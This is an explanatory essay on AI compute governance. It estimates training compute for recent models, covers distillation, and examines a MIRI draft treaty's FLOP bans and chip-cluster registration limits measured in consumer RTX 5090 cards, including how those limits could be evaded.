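Kimi K2.5, by the Chinese company Moonshot, scores within two points of GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Training it would take about 3,500 RTX 5090s running for 100 days at the cluster rate. The best models have since improved, but a model below the EU threshold can be far better than GPT-4, which was above it.

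The best evidence below 10^24 FLOP is indirect. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion per token. Pretraining it would exceed 10^24 FLOP only with more than 55 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for the previous generation, Qwen3. At 36 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 390 RTX 5090s for 100 days at the cluster rate. Reinforcement learning would add to the total. The model scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025.

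### Distillation

Small models can gain much of their ability from larger ones through distillation, a term developers now use for training a smaller model on a larger model's answers. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 series.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with Qwen2.5 models trained on its answers. The compute column gives Epoch AI's estimate for R1 and, for the other models, a figure calculated from their nominal sizes and Qwen2.5's 18 trillion training tokens.

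| Model | Compute before distillation, FLOP | AIME (competition math) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

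Distillation takes very little compute. About 4 billion tokens of R1's answers are enough, according to Epoch AI, and training the 32-billion-parameter model on them takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A server with eight RTX 5090s could do this in about six days at the cluster rate. It would also have enough memory, since the LLMQ software has trained a model of that size on four RTX 4090s.

The table also shows the limits of distillation, because scores on the harder tests fall quickly as the model shrinks. Small models recall less knowledge, and they may do well on the benchmarks their training targeted but worse elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten. The companies with the best models can also withhold them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of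 training on its models' answers, so the results of a run below the threshold may depend partly on someone else's run above it.

### A proposed ban above 10^24 FLOP

One response to stronger small models is to set lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with several such limits. Its four authors work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

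| Training compute | Consequence in the draft | RTX 5090s for 100 days, cluster rate | RTX 5090s for 100 days, home rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training new models | 600 | 2,600 |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty | 60 | 260 |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 6 | 26 |

The proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, though exceptions could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and training data before starting and use only methods on an official list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would also have to approve the run in writing. Puro-2B, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B fall within this range.

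Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would stay below every limit in the table. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already public, and aim to prevent only large modifications. But distillation can add a lot of capability through a small modification.

### The cluster limit in gaming cards

The draft also requires owners to register any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and to place it in a monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections between machines, or work together over a network. Measured by peak 16-bit speed, 75 RTX 5090s are just below the limit. At the cluster rate, they would take eight days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 2.2 years to reach 10^24, close to the 7.3 days and two years Scher and colleagues calculate for 16 H100s.

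However, the draft adds up the chips' export-control scores, and gaming cards do better on those scores than they do in training. By that measure, only 37 RTX 5090s could remain unregistered.

In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit, under which a group of chips also needs registration if its total memory exceeds 1,280 GB, the equivalent of 16 H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition left a gap, since an evader could secretly spread thousands of GPUs over many small sites. The sites would break the rules by working together, but if inspectors found one, its operators could deny any connection to the others. In MIRI's simulations, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, and an evader would need five times as many sites.

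| Card | Limit by 16-bit speed | Limit by export-control score | Limit by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 75 | 37 | 40 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 95 | 47 | 53 |
| RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 222 | 111 | 53 |

*Largest number of cards that could stay unregistered under each measure.*

It is not entirely clear whether the memory limit applies to gaming cards. MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", the stacked memory in data-center GPUs, which would exclude the cheaper GDDR memory in gaming cards. But the definition itself uses the term "accelerator memory", and the draft's list of AI chips includes GPUs and hardware that people can repurpose for AI, so the most natural reading is that GDDR counts. Counting it halves the permitted number of RTX 3090s but makes little difference for the two newer cards, because the export-control score already sets a lower limit for them.

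Even the strictest of these limits leaves room for evasion at 10^24 FLOP. Seventeen sites with 37 RTX 5090s each could do that much training in 100 days at the cluster rate, ignoring losses from communication between sites. Each site could hold a full replica of a 91-billion-parameter model if it kept the optimizer data in main memory, and would draw about 28 kW, as much as a modest server room. MIRI expects an evader to need tens of thousands of sites, which would make whistleblowers and inspections very effective, but that estimate is for frontier models, and far fewer people would have to keep 17 sites secret.

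### How low a limit can go

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the training compute of the leading models of 2025. Nobody can predict how much compute it will take to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute. A limit with a safety margin therefore has to cover some models that are harmless today.

The proposal is also meant to spare ordinary owners. A single RTX 5090 would take about 20 months to reach 10^22 FLOP at the cluster rate, so nobody would do it by accident on a gaming PC. The proposal describes 16 H100s as a $500,000 purchase that individuals rarely make, and 75 RTX 5090s cost about the same at November 2026 prices.

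Laboratories and small companies are closer to the limits. One server with eight RTX 5090s reaches 10^22 FLOP in 75 days. A university group like the one behind Puro-2B would therefore need foreign inspectors to approve a 2-billion-parameter model, and would have to register its 96 cards. Just 38 RTX 5090s, which cost $76,000 at list price, would exceed the limit when measured by export-control score. The draft counts chips in the same place even if they aren't connected, so a visual-effects studio, an esports venue or a retailer's warehouse could need registration too. The authors leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex, which could exempt such owners. They also suggest that owners of small clusters could move them to larger data centers and use them remotely.

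The difficulty of enforcement also restricts how low a chip limit can be. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. They set their limit at 16 H100s partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, although they say it might have to fall to eight.

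Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. One RTX 5090 performs about 1/600 of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If a dangerous model took 10^24 FLOP today, one card could train it in 100 days after about six years of threefold annual progress, less than three years of tenfold annual progress, or almost 14 years at Gundlach's rate. These figures ignore the card's small memory, which would delay the date, and faster future cards, which would bring it forward.

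The authors doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and consider it morally undesirable to try. They therefore propose restricting research into better general-purpose training methods, including methods for training over the internet, rather than relying on lowering the limits year after year. This would protect gamers from ever-tighter rules, but researchers could no longer freely do or publish work like most of the studies on scattered training.

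Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps among one to ten people. This would convince only someone who already expects superintelligence soon. For a government that mainly wants developers to report on their models, as the EU and California do, the same measures would be disproportionate. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring is less useful for governments that accept less assurance.

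A training limit, however low, does not affect models that are already public. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1 TB, which would fit in the memory of 32 RTX 5090s. That many GPUs would fall below all three versions of the cluster limit, and the draft would let their owner keep running existing models.
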